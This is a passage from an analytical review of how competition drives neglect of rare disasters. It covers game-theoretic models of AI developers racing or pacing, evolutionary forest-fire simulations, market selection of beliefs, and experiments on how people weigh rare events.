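| 1% | 10.0 | 11.1 | Racing | None |
| 2.5% | 10.0 | 9.5 | Racing or pacing | 1.8 years |
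| 4% | 10.0 | 8.3 | Racing or pacing | 10 years |
| 6% | 10.0 | 7.1 | Pacing | Any |

Pacing holds when the firms can see each other's progress, because if one speeds up, the other immediately does too. The first firm then faces the danger of a race without gaining a lead. This threat is weaker if new systems become visible only when a firm deploys them, because a firm can then race in secret and keep the lead it has built even after its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal progress.

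Tan is more cautious about transparency. He expects monitoring to make a race less intense while both developers are far from success, but thinks a developer that learns its rival is about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system to get there first.

Pacing also requires that safety not be too far behind. If the leader is far enough above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up so much growth and facing so much danger in the meantime that the firms race forever. Even when pacing is possible, firms may not choose it. In the version with hidden capabilities, racing together remains an equilibrium at every level of hazard, because when the firms are tied, one slowing down alone does not reduce the danger.

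### Why the answers differ

Tan varies how much a catastrophe costs, while Fudenberg and Koh vary how likely it is and assume that it always costs the firms their future profits. This difference explains only part of the papers' disagreement, because raising the catastrophe's cost to the firms would encourage pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model but has no effect on the decision to go first in Tan's.

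The two models differ in what a developer expects to happen if it holds back. Tan's developer expects its rival to deploy at once, so holding back would forfeit the prize without preventing a catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader can lower the danger by itself, and firms that are tied can make their restraint depend on each other's. Firms that hold back can also resume at any time, whereas deployment in Tan's model is final.

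Both results appear in a simpler game in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025). Two countries each choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace. One of them will reach AGI first, which is worth A to that country and B to the other. If either accelerates, each suffers an expected loss of c. They have equal chances of being first if they choose the same pace. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x.

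Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30 percent. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth 16 to it. If c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, a country whose rival stays at the baseline does better to stay there too. But if the rival accelerates, both countries will suffer c anyway, so accelerating is again worth 16. The larger catastrophe therefore makes joint restraint stable, but joint acceleration remains stable too.

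Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start a race, while he describes a race in which acceleration is already the default. The reply is sound, but it means that his result only shows what a developer should do if its rival's plans are fixed, not that they are fixed.

The less likely a catastrophe is, the worse it must be to deter a developer. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) describes two sides deciding whether to build a superintelligent AI, where losing control of it harms both. If the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint is stable once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. By the same formula, a one-in-a-thousand risk would deter only a side that considered catastrophe about a thousand times as bad as winning was good.

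Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race in which AGI might arrive in any round and both countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does. The longer race can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. With c at 10 and a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, two countries that must each commit to one pace can both stay at the baseline if careful development earns at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. Careful development might earn that much if customers pay more for reliable systems, but if accelerating earns more, the longer race makes restraint harder. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that existential risks that accumulate during a race could create conditions for cooperation.

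The risk also depends on how the developer that is behind responds. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a risky technology immediately or wait until they have learned how to make it safer. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If the states are very hostile and the one behind is close, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if it draws level. A lead may therefore make the other side desperate, which complicates the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that a lead gives room for safety.

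As in Polborn's model, safer technology can also encourage more risk-taking. Stafford and colleagues find that this added risk-taking shrinks or reverses the benefit of safer technology when states have been avoiding the most dangerous technologies.

AI development has features of both models. Companies release a series of systems and can respond to each other's releases, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But they cannot fully see each other's internal work, and when several are nearly tied, a pause by one barely reduces the danger. If one of them also believed that the next system would permanently decide the race, its situation would be close to the one Tan describes.

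### How much faster competitors might go

In Gan's model, three AI companies go through a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. When they compete, takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. When a rule sets the same share for all three to maximize their joint value, takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent.

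Delay helps in this model because safety research continues in the meantime and makes every later system less dangerous. But delay also leaves the companies exposed for longer to the systems they already have. When the companies develop at the speed the race produces, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points on balance.

A competing company would not delay a month for that reduction. Each month it saves is worth 2.75 percent of its expected payoff, with 0.25 points coming from receiving the payoff sooner and 2.5 points from a better chance of winning the commercial prize. Because the company counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, it is willing to add three times 2.75, or about 8.3 points of hazard, to save a month. Under the common rule, all of the hazard counts and beating a rival earns no credit, so saving a month justifies adding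 only 0.25 points.

The companies therefore hurry both because they are competing for the prize and because each disregards the hazard it imposes on the others. Removing either cause slows them dramatically.

| | Hazard accepted to save a month (percentage points) | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
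| No externality | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction achieved by the common rule. If the externality is removed first, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for 39 percent of the total reduction. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. When developers ignore two-thirds of the hazard, every other reason to hurry, including the contest, has three times the effect. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the reduction.

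The average falls to 44 percent when Gan assumes that racing has a 25 percent chance of ending in catastrophe instead of 75 percent. The externality then explains more of the gap than the contest does, so which of the two is more important in the model depends on the assumed chance of catastrophe.

One company can achieve little by slowing down alone. If it adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. Extra safety work also has a limited effect if companies can still choose their speed. Raising every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, and the companies respond by moving more computing power into capability research. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which sets no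 limit on speed, will not slow the race.

More surprisingly, open source would also slow the companies to the pace of the common rule. Gan imagines every company publishing its capability findings immediately, so that all of them advance together. This removes the contest, because no company can get ahead. It also removes the externality, because one company's research moves all three forward, and its contribution to the speed it benefits from is no larger than its share of the danger.

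Real open-source releases come after a delay, leave some research private, and help foreign rivals. The model also counts only loss of control over AI as a catastrophe, so the calculation omits the danger of people misusing the published findings.

The 18 months is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the number of companies. He also assumed that competing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that split. The contest's large role follows partly from that choice. Other assumptions include the size of the commercial prize, the discount rate and the speed at which computing power grows. The model's result of 69 months depends on all of these inputs.

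Even the lower figure of 25 percent is too high for a rare catastrophe. Gan reports that below about 12 percent, no contest, however weak or strong, reproduces the assumed speed, because the externality and the wish to be paid sooner are already enough to make companies spend half their computing power on capability research. If his figures are scaled down further, the common rule would also lead to that speed once the chance of catastrophe fell to about 4 percent, because it counts only losses to the companies themselves. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, an agreement among competitors would then leave everyone else exposed to the rarest disasters.

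## Simulations of competing systems exposed to rare shocks

In the equilibrium models, developers know the hazard and choose how much of it to accept. Selection among competitors can happen without anyone making that choice, and its outcome depends on how often disasters happen, how many competitors survive them and where the replacements come from. Researchers have studied selection by simulating populations of very simple competitors, exposing them to random shocks and recording which kinds last.

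### Hares and tortoises

In *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) simulated competitors that differ in how much rare events count towards their success. The paper is about biological evolution, but they noted that the model could equally well describe competing technologies or companies.

Each organism is a grid of 16 by 16 cells, and each cell is either occupied or vacant. A spark lands on one cell. If that cell is occupied, it burns along with every occupied cell connected to it. The organism's yield is the share of the grid that is still occupied afterwards. A full grid would lose everything to any spark, so a good layout leaves some cells vacant to form firebreaks.

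By the paper's formula, about 91 percent of sparks land in the upper left quarter of the grid. About 1 in 445 lands in the lower right quarter, and these sparks are the model's rare disasters.

Zhou and colleagues score "tortoises" on their average yield over all possible sparks, weighted by probability. They score "hares" on a single random spark in each generation, the same one for every hare. Sparks rarely land in the lower right corner, so in almost every generation a firebreak there reduces a hare's yield with no benefit.

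The simulation starts with 500 hares and 500 tortoises, each a random grid of cells. In each generation every organism has two offspring, and in one of them an average of one cell flips between occupied and vacant. Organisms with a yield below 0.4 die. The program then removes the lowest scorers of either type until 1,000 organisms remain. But it always keeps the 50 best hares and the 50 best tortoises, even if they would otherwise have died, so the two types compete for the other 900 places.

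Both types evolve dense blocks of occupied cells separated by straight firebreaks, and both protect the upper left corner well. The tortoises also keep a diagonal firebreak towards the lower right. The hares lose theirs and fill the space, which gives them a higher yield as long as no spark lands there. The hares soon take nearly all the contested places, leaving the tortoises with only their protected 50.

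Eventually a spark lands in the lower right and burns a large part of every hare. A grid that is 90 percent full dies if the fire takes more than half of its cells, so the hares fall to their protected minimum of 50. Both populations then have room to double every generation, and they fill the 1,000 places again in three or four generations. The hares then drive the tortoises back down to 50, and the cycle repeats.

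The hares neglect a rare risk and fail together, but the simulation's rules produce some of this directly. All hares face the same spark and become nearly identical within a run, so it is unsurprising that they fail together. A tortoise's score is an average, so one unlucky spark cannot push it below 0.4. Zhou and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing the tortoises with organisms that also face single sparks but mutate slowly. The results were similar, which suggests that a careful type doesn't need to foresee rare events if it changes slowly enough.

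The simulation also varies how organisms are scored, but never how strongly they compete. Zhou and colleagues point out that an engineer working alone could produce a hare-like layout by choosing to risk disaster for better short-term performance. Competition between the types, by contrast, removes most of the tortoises, so nearly the whole population is vulnerable when the spark arrives.

The cycle depends on the protected places. Without them, all the survivors descend from a single ancestor within about 10 generations, before either type has evolved much, so the winning type is a matter of luck. If the tortoises win, they last forever. If the hares win, they grow denser until one spark in the lower right kills them all, and no tortoises are left to replace them. Real industries may or may not have an equivalent of the protected places. For example, some customers might keep a few cautious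 firms in business through the good years, and new careless firms might appear after a crash.

Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2005), in *Evolutionary dynamics and highly optimized tolerance*, connected two habitats by migration. In one, sparks are concentrated in a corner and organisms evolve into specialists like the hares. In the other, sparks are equally likely everywhere and organisms evolve into generalists with firebreaks all over the grid. This version has no protected places, as the 2002 paper explains, and a rare spark eventually wipes out all the specialists. Generalists then move in, adapt and become vulnerable in turn. Generalists survive in this model only because the sparks that are rare in the first habitat are common in the second.

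In these simulations, a firebreak takes up space that could have been productive. *Asymmetric Evolvability Leads to Specialization without Trade-Offs*, a later theoretical paper in biology, finds that populations can specialize even when doing well in one environment doesn't require doing worse in another. Performance in rare environments can decay because selection on it is weak. If the same holds for firms, they could lose the ability to handle a rare emergency even if keeping it cost almost nothing.

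### Highly optimized tolerance

The hares and tortoises are both examples of highly optimized tolerance, an idea Carlson and Doyle introduced in the late 1990s. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* describes how design or natural selection can tune a system for high output in the presence of some hazard. The resulting system is efficient, highly structured and able to withstand the disturbances it was tuned for, but it is extremely sensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances.

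Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out the mathematics for a forest whose owner wants the highest average yield. Firebreaks divide the forest into patches, and a spark burns the whole patch it lands in. Larger patches need fewer firebreaks but lose more trees when they burn. In two dimensions, the best patch size at any point is

s = (ag/p)^(2/3)

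where p is the likelihood of a spark at that point, a is the cost of a firebreak per unit of length, and g depends on the shape of the patches. Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the patches should be 100 times larger.

This forest has a single owner who knows all the probabilities and has no rivals, yet its rarest fires are its largest. A huge loss in a lightly protected area therefore does not by itself show that anyone underweighted the risk.

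For some common patterns of sparks, fire sizes in the model follow a power law in which fires at least ten times as large are about 32 times rarer. In real forests they are only about three times rarer, according to measurements that Newman and colleagues cite, so the model badly underestimates how often large fires occur. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) notes that the exact pattern of sizes depends on what the system optimizes and under what constraints.

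Newman and colleagues then considered an owner who especially dislikes large losses. In one version, the owner regards losing 90 percent of the forest as about 140 times as bad as losing half. This owner makes the largest patches much smaller, and the average yield falls only from 0.904 to 0.900. An even more cautious owner gets an average yield of 0.888. In this model, almost complete protection against the worst fires reduces the average yield only slightly, though Newman and colleagues warn that the reduction could be larger in other models. They suggest that selection might favor the cautious designs over long periods.

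Zhou and colleagues used their simulation to argue against self-organized criticality, another explanation of large disasters. According to this theory, many systems drift by themselves towards a critical point, where a small disturbance can set off an avalanche of any size. If so, a mass extinction could happen without an unusual cause.

The theory, applied to the grids, starts from the fact that yield is low when a grid is nearly empty or nearly full, so the best density lies in between. On a grid with randomly placed trees, the best density is the critical one, at which connected clusters first stretch across the whole grid. But evolved grids are not random, and Zhou and colleagues found that grids which start at the critical point evolve towards much higher densities and yields. To make a population settle at the critical point, they would have to assume that offspring inherit only their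 parent's density and get an entirely new random layout, which is nothing like biological inheritance.

This argument is convincing for their own model, but it doesn't rule out criticality in other systems. The difference matters for prevention because, if highly optimized tolerance is the right description, large disasters start where barriers are missing, and an inspector could look for those places in advance.

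Zhou and colleagues also argue that the rarity of a disturbance can matter more than its strength. They suggest that large meteor impacts were so destructive partly because surface life had evolved during the long intervals between them. The impacts would hardly have affected microbes deep underground.

### One forest with many owners

*Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) divides a simulated forest among different numbers of owners, each of whom plants whatever is best for their own land. It tests whether dividing control makes disasters larger, which the hares and tortoises simulation does not.

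In its simplest version, the model is a line of cells. Suppose the line has 10,000 cells and planting a tree costs half of what a surviving tree is worth. A single owner would leave a gap after about every 70 trees, so a fire would burn less than 1 percent of the line. If every cell had a different owner, each would plant unless their own tree had at least a 50 percent chance of burning, and the unbroken rows would be between about 2,500 and 5,000 trees long. The owners know the risk exactly, but each ignores the danger that their tree creates for everyone else's, which is the same externality as in Gan's model of AI companies.

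The main simulation uses a grid of 128 by 128 cells and between 1 and 16,384 owners. Vorobeychik and colleagues measured the fire size that only a tenth of fires exceed, and it increased consistently with the number of owners.

Total yield stays close to the optimum across a wide range of settings until there are about 256 owners. Owners with a reasonable amount of land build firebreaks to protect themselves from fires on neighboring land, and adjacent owners sometimes build a shared one. Up to about 1,000 owners, more land is left vacant than a single owner would leave, because so many owners are protecting their own plots. With several thousand owners, each plot is too small to justify a firebreak, and if planting is free, total yield falls almost to zero.

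Dividing the forest among several owners can also make it safer when conditions change. A single owner concentrates firebreaks where sparks are most common, while many owners spread them more evenly. When Vorobeychik and colleagues moved the center of the sparks to random places, forests with 16 to 1,024 owners lost less of their yield than the forest with one owner. A moderate number of independent decision-makers may therefore handle unfamiliar risks better than a single one, though they may do slightly worse against familiar risks.

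A fine for planting trees does not solve the problem. With few owners, it has little effect or lowers the total yield. With one owner per cell, even a small fine raises the yield a lot, but larger fines add little more, and the yield never quite reaches the optimum.

The simulation is good evidence about what happens when people share a hazard, but it leaves out competitive pressure. An owner gains nothing when a neighbor's trees burn, and there is no prize for growing the most.

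### Links that protect and spread damage

In *Cascades of Failure and Extinction in Evolving Complex Systems*, Ormerod and Colbaugh (2006) studied how connections between agents affect the size of disasters. They placed 100 agents around a circle and gave each a random fitness between 0 and 1. In every period, a shock of random size hits one agent and all others within a random distance. Those whose fitness is below the size of the shock die, and new agents with the same fitness replace them.

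Agents can also form alliances, which make them fitter. An alliance might raise one agent's fitness from 0.5 to 0.7, but the same alliance would raise an agent already at 0.9 only to 0.94. Shocks that hit an agent's allies also harm the agent, even if it is far from the shock, but the damage weakens as it passes from ally to ally. If an ally dies, the agent loses the alliance's entire benefit.

Ormerod and Colbaugh ran the model 100 times for 1,000 periods, first without alliances and then with a 30 percent chance in each period that any two unallied agents would form one. They tried three distributions of shock sizes: uniform (equally likely across the whole range), normal (mostly between 0.3 and 0.7), and beta (mostly small, with only 3 percent above 0.5).

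| Shock sizes | Events killing under 10% of agents, without alliances | With alliances | Events killing over 90%, without alliances | With alliances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24.8% | 72.5% | 0.98% | 2.74% |
| Normal | 13.8% | 71.1% | 0.03% | 0.73% |
| Beta | 46.3% | 91.5% | 0.01% | 0.18% |

Under all three patterns, alliances make most extinction events smaller but increase the share that are near-total. That share roughly triples with uniform shocks and rises about twentyfold with the other two patterns. These are shares of extinction events, so if alliances also reduced the number of events, the frequency of near-total extinctions rose by less than these ratios.

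Ormerod and Colbaugh see the same pattern in the US power grid. They report that better connections reduced the total number of outages, but very large ones became more frequent. Similarly, the ten linked firms in the earlier example are safer on average but can all fail in the same year.

The agents in this model do not compete directly, since none gains when another dies. They form alliances at random, without weighing the risks. The model therefore tests the effect of connections, not rivalry. It would support the claim that competition causes correlated failures only if competition also led firms to form more links, but rivals might equally avoid depending on each other.

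The risk of near-total extinction depends on how similar the agents are as well as how connected they are. Without alliances, near-total extinctions became much more common when Ormerod and Colbaugh gave all the agents in a run the same initial fitness, because one unlucky draw made every agent weak. Adding a few alliances made these extinctions rarer, but adding more made them more common again.

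Mehrotra, Soni and Jain also found that diversity helps a system survive. They modeled an evolving network that grows, remains stable for a while and then collapses, and it lasted much longer when it had more kinds of components. Most of its crashes happened because it had lost alternative pathways between components, so a system like this can fail without a large outside shock.

### When carelessness pays in the long run

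A simple calculation shows how rare a disaster must be for selection to favor ignoring it. Suppose a careless type of firm grows 2 percent faster per period than a careful type, but loses 95 percent of its size whenever disaster strikes, while the careful type loses nothing. After T periods and one disaster, the careless type's size relative to the careful type's has changed by a factor of 1.02^T × 0.05. It breaks even when this equals 1:

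T = ln 20 / ln 1.02 ≈ 151

If disasters come less often than about once every 151 periods, the careless type gains on the careful type in the long run. With one disaster every 200 periods, the ratio of careless to careful grows about 2.6 times as large from one disaster to the next. With one every 100 periods, the ratio shrinks by almost two-thirds each time.

The break-even interval depends less on the severity of the disaster than on how much precautions slow growth. If the careless type lost 99.9 percent instead of 95 percent, it would have a fiftieth as many survivors, but the break-even interval would only rise from 151 to 349 periods. The cautious forest described by Newman and colleagues yields 0.900 instead of 0.904. If yields translated directly into growth, the careless type would come out ahead only if disasters were rarer than about once in 675 periods.

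Selection may also favor a different type of firm from one that maximizes its expected size. Suppose disaster has a 1 percent chance of striking in each period. The careless type's expected size then grows by about 1 percent per period relative to the careful type's. But this average depends on a few histories with unusually few disasters. In a typical long history, the careless type shrinks by about 1 percent per period. Selection would eventually remove it, even though every firm had correctly maximized its expected size.

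"Eventually" can be a long time. There is a 37 percent chance that no disaster occurs in the first 100 periods, and if none does, careless firms would be seven times as large as careful ones that started at the same size. In an industry with 1,000 places split equally between the two types at the start, the careful type would be down to its last place after about 350 periods without a disaster. If a disaster came after that, there might be no careful firms left to take over, as happens to the hares without protected places.

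### Markets in which traders can bet on disaster

People who underestimate rare events can fare worse in financial markets, because other traders can profit from their mistake. The market selection hypothesis, which goes back to Milton Friedman, holds that traders with inaccurate beliefs gradually lose their money to traders with more accurate ones.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that in a complete market, where people can trade claims on every possible event, only beliefs and patience determine whether a trader survives in the long run. Among equally patient traders, the market selects for those who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and whose initial beliefs did not rule out the truth.

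Suppose the chance of a disaster is 1 percent a year. An accurate trader puts 1 percent of their wealth into claims that pay out after a disaster and 99 percent into claims that pay out otherwise. An optimist who thinks the chance is 0.1 percent puts only 0.1 percent into disaster claims. In a year without a disaster, the optimist gains about 0.9 percent relative to the accurate trader, but a disaster cuts the optimist's relative wealth by 90 percent. Over a long period, the optimist falls behind by an average of about 1.4 percent a year.

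That 1.4 percent is the relative entropy between the optimist's beliefs and the truth, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) uses the same measure to work out which traders survive. An optimist patient enough to keep 1.4 percent more of their wealth invested each year would make up for the error and keep pace with the accurate trader.

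This selection is slow when disasters are rare. A 50-year period without one is still more likely than not, and over that period the optimist would gain 57 percent relative to the accurate trader.

Later work mostly supports the result for complete markets but adds conditions. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) largely confirmed it for traders who differ in their beliefs and habits and who learn over time. In a later paper, Blume and Easley showed that the necessary conditions economists had identified for survival were not sufficient. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) finds in a model that traders who are less than fully rational can persist, depending on how the types of trader affect each other and on the different frictions they face.

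Blume and Easley found that the hypothesis fails in incomplete markets, which are the more relevant case for technology developers. Trout's figures on insurance suggest that nobody can buy enough cover for a global catastrophe, so a firm that judges the risk correctly has no easy way to profit from a rival's mistake. And a trader who predicted a disaster correctly could not collect if it destroyed the market itself.

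### Disasters that leave no survivors

If a disaster kills careful and careless types alike, nothing offsets the careless type's 2 percent faster growth, whether the disaster comes after 10 periods or 10,000.

*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, a forum post, imagines strong evidence that a monster will wake in about 200 years and destroy humanity unless people pay for a defense they could realistically afford. The post predicts that they would not pay, because leaders who spent money on the defense would lose ground to leaders who spent it on growth, armies or popular programs.

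According to the post, selection can produce good preparation only if disasters are frequent enough to reward it and mild enough to leave survivors. Immune systems evolved under these conditions, since infections are common and most hosts survive them. If disasters are too rare, those who prepare for them waste resources that their rivals put to use. Preparation for familiar disasters may also be useless against new ones.

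The post's author adds that even a 1 percent risk per century would leave only a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years. The author thinks the full argument could easily be wrong, but is likely enough to be right to deserve attention.

One weakness of the argument is its assumption that competition is nearly perfect, so that anyone who spends a little on safety loses. Real governments and companies often have resources to spare. For example, countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although it helped that substitutes were fairly cheap.

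Competitors can also learn from smaller disasters, because tribes, companies and states have often collapsed one at a time while their neighbors survived. A country that prepares for ordinary epidemics loses fewer workers to illness and is also better prepared for an extraordinary one. This argument is strongest when the large disaster resembles the small ones, and weaker for a new technology whose first serious accident might be its worst.

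People can also plan for events that have never affected selection. Almost any goal requires staying alive, so those who understand a danger have a reason to prevent it even if prevention gives them no advantage over their rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, firms can agree to hold back to avoid a catastrophe that has never happened.

But foresight doesn't remove the externality. A country that spent half its income on deflecting an asteroid would also save its rivals, and would end up much poorer than them. Every country might understand the danger and still wait for another to pay. The hypothesis therefore seems too strong as a prediction that civilizations will fail, but it identifies a real problem, because only foresight and agreement can correct the neglect of a disaster that kills everyone.

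Biologists have studied a related process called evolutionary suicide, in which a population adapts in a way that threatens its survival, without needing an external shock. A trait can spread because it helps individuals compete with their neighbors, while making the whole population less viable. Typically, the population eventually crosses a tipping point beyond which it can no longer sustain itself.

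*Prisoner's Dilemma in Cancer Metabolism* describes a model of tumor cells in which some cells use glycolysis, which gets energy from sugar inefficiently and releases lactic acid. The population grows at first, but once these cells make up about 10 percent of it, the acid kills cells faster than they can multiply. The paper describes the cells as destroying themselves by being "overly efficient competitors."

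In the same kind of model, evolution can instead make a population more stable. *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals* finds that this usually happens when organisms evolve in how they choose where to live. The population dies out only in some cases, such as when individuals divide resources so that no one gets enough and a population below a certain size cannot recover. In another model, of predators whose diet changes as they grow, cannibalism prevents extinction.

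*Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that evolutionary suicide appears in many ecological models but that empirical researchers have paid it little attention. The models show that competition can destroy a whole population without any outside shock, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, even among animals and plants.

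## Experiments on how people judge rare events

The simulated organisms make no judgments, so misjudgment cannot explain why they neglect rare disasters. People, however, may misjudge rare events, and experiments can test whether they do so even when they have no rivals and bear the whole loss themselves. The result depends largely on how they learn about the odds.

### Described and experienced odds

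Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered 100 Israeli students choices between gambles for small amounts of money. In one choice, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Half of the students read the odds on a screen. The other half could press two unlabeled buttons as often as they liked, at no cost, to see sample outcomes before choosing a button for real. Of those who read the odds, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who sampled.

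| Gamble | Certain alternative | Rare outcome | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |

In all four choices, the rare outcome had less influence on the students who sampled. Earlier research had found that people who are told the odds tend to give rare events more weight than their probability warrants. Hertwig and colleagues concluded that people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight.

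The main cause is that people stop sampling early. The students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times, or about seven per button, and an outcome with a 10 percent probability has a 48 percent chance of never appearing in seven presses. In the first choice in the table, 12 of the 25 students who sampled saw the large loss less often than its probability implied, and all 12 took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13.

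Rarer events are even easier to miss. An event with a 1 percent chance of occurring in each trial has an 82 percent chance of never appearing in 20 independent trials (0.99^20). Anyone who sees it will have seen it in at least 5 percent of their trials. So if many people each observe 20 trials, most will never see the event and a few will greatly overestimate its probability, although the average of their observed frequencies will be about right.

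*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined data on over 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 participants. On average, choices based on description and choices based on experience differed by 10 to 13 percentage points, depending on the measure. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain, as in the table, but by one of the two measures it nearly vanished when both options were risky. People who could sample freely took a median of 20 draws, and in 36 percent of cases they never saw at least one possible outcome.

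Missed outcomes don't explain the whole difference, because experiments that reduced or eliminated this sampling error still found an average gap of about 15 points. People may also give more weight to recent outcomes, which would make a rare event less influential because it has usually not happened lately. Hertwig and colleagues found that the second half of a student's draws predicted the final choice better than the first half, but later studies have had mixed results.

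Developers of a new technology may have had no disasters themselves, which could lead them to underweight the risk, but they may also read explicit estimates of its probability, which could lead them to overweight it. These experiments therefore provide evidence that people neglect rare risks only in the case of those who rely mainly on their own experience.

The stakes were also tiny compared with a developer's. Wulff and colleagues found no evidence that paying people according to their choices changed the gap, and in one study they reviewed, multiplying the incentives by ten increased the number of draws from 11 to 33. Even 33 draws would miss a 1 percent event 72 percent of the time. Besides sampling, a company can employ engineers to look for failures that have never happened. None of the participants faced a loss that would have stopped them from ever playing again.

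### Searching with a rival

If people miss rare events because they stop looking too soon, competition could make this worse. Phillips, Hertwig and colleagues (2014) studied this in *Rivals in the dark*, using a game played by 180 students in Basel. Players could draw balls with replacement from two on-screen urns, each holding 100 numbered balls, to find out which urn had the higher average. Some students played alone. The others played in pairs, where the first to stop drawing chose an urn and the rival got the other.

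Students playing alone took a median of 18 draws. With a rival, the median game ended after one draw, which was compulsory. Some of this reduction is automatic, because the faster player ends the search for both. But when Phillips and colleagues paired the solitary players and counted only the shorter search in each pair, the median was still 11.

The students had good reason to hurry. In the paper's simulations, a player whose rival will stop after eight draws has an 83 percent chance of getting the better urn by stopping after seven, an 80 percent chance by stopping after five, and a 16 percent chance by stopping after nine. In the experiment, students who played alone got the better urn 71 percent of the time. Among those with rivals, players who chose first got it 58 percent of the time, and players who had to take the remaining urn got it 42 percent of the time.

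Hurrying did not harm the two players as a pair, because one of them always got the better urn. The game also had no very rare events, since every outcome had a probability of at least 22 percent. It therefore shows that rivalry can make people search much less for information, but not that searching less causes disasters.

In the dissertation that includes the experiment, *Adaptive Information Search and Judgment Strategies in Solitary and Competitive Tasks*, Phillips (2014) predicts that people who choose quickly under competition will grossly underestimate rare events. His possible example is Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 because long-term use at high doses carried a rare risk of heart attack and stroke. Doctors had prescribed it to more than 80 million people. Phillips acknowledges that he does not know whether Merck tested the drug too little, so the case is only an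 illustration.

The effect of a shorter search depends on how rare the event is. The table shows the chance that a person who makes the experiment's median number of draws never sees the event, assuming every draw comes from the dangerous option.

| Probability of the event per draw | Missed in 18 draws (alone) | Missed in 1 draw (with a rival) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 90% |
| 1% | 83% | 99% |
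| 0.1% | 98% | 99.9% |

Competition makes a large difference for an event with a 10 percent probability but very little for one with a 0.1 percent probability, because even people searching alone would almost certainly miss the rarer event. Learning from experience therefore fails for the rarest disasters with or without competition. Competition could still matter if it reduced other safety work, such as analyzing a design for weaknesses.

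Frey (2020), in *Decisions from experience*, tested rivalry in games where rare outcomes mattered. The 277 online participants chose between two options that usually differed by about 2 points. In some versions, one option also had rare extreme outcomes, which made the long-run difference 40 points. Before choosing, participants sampled the options about 14 times when alone and about 4 times when they had a rival. Neither group sampled more when there were rare extremes.

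| Version of the game | Chose the better option alone | Chose the better option with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| No rare extremes | 90% | 83% |
| Rare extremes | 89% | 74% |
| Rarer or harder-to-detect extremes | 74% | 62% |

The figures for rivals include only the players who stopped first and exclude those left with an option they had not chosen. Rivalry led to worse choices in every version, and its effect was larger when rare extremes mattered. This is the most direct support in these experiments for the claim that competition adds to the neglect of rare events, although the games involved only modest gains.

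Even so, a short search was not necessarily a mistake. With a rival, each draw took longer because the players had to wait for each other. When Frey took this time into account, the players with rivals were closer to the most efficient amount of search than those playing alone. On average, players with rivals rated the importance of choosing first at 70 out of 100, but most cared more about getting the better option.

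### Systems that fail as a whole

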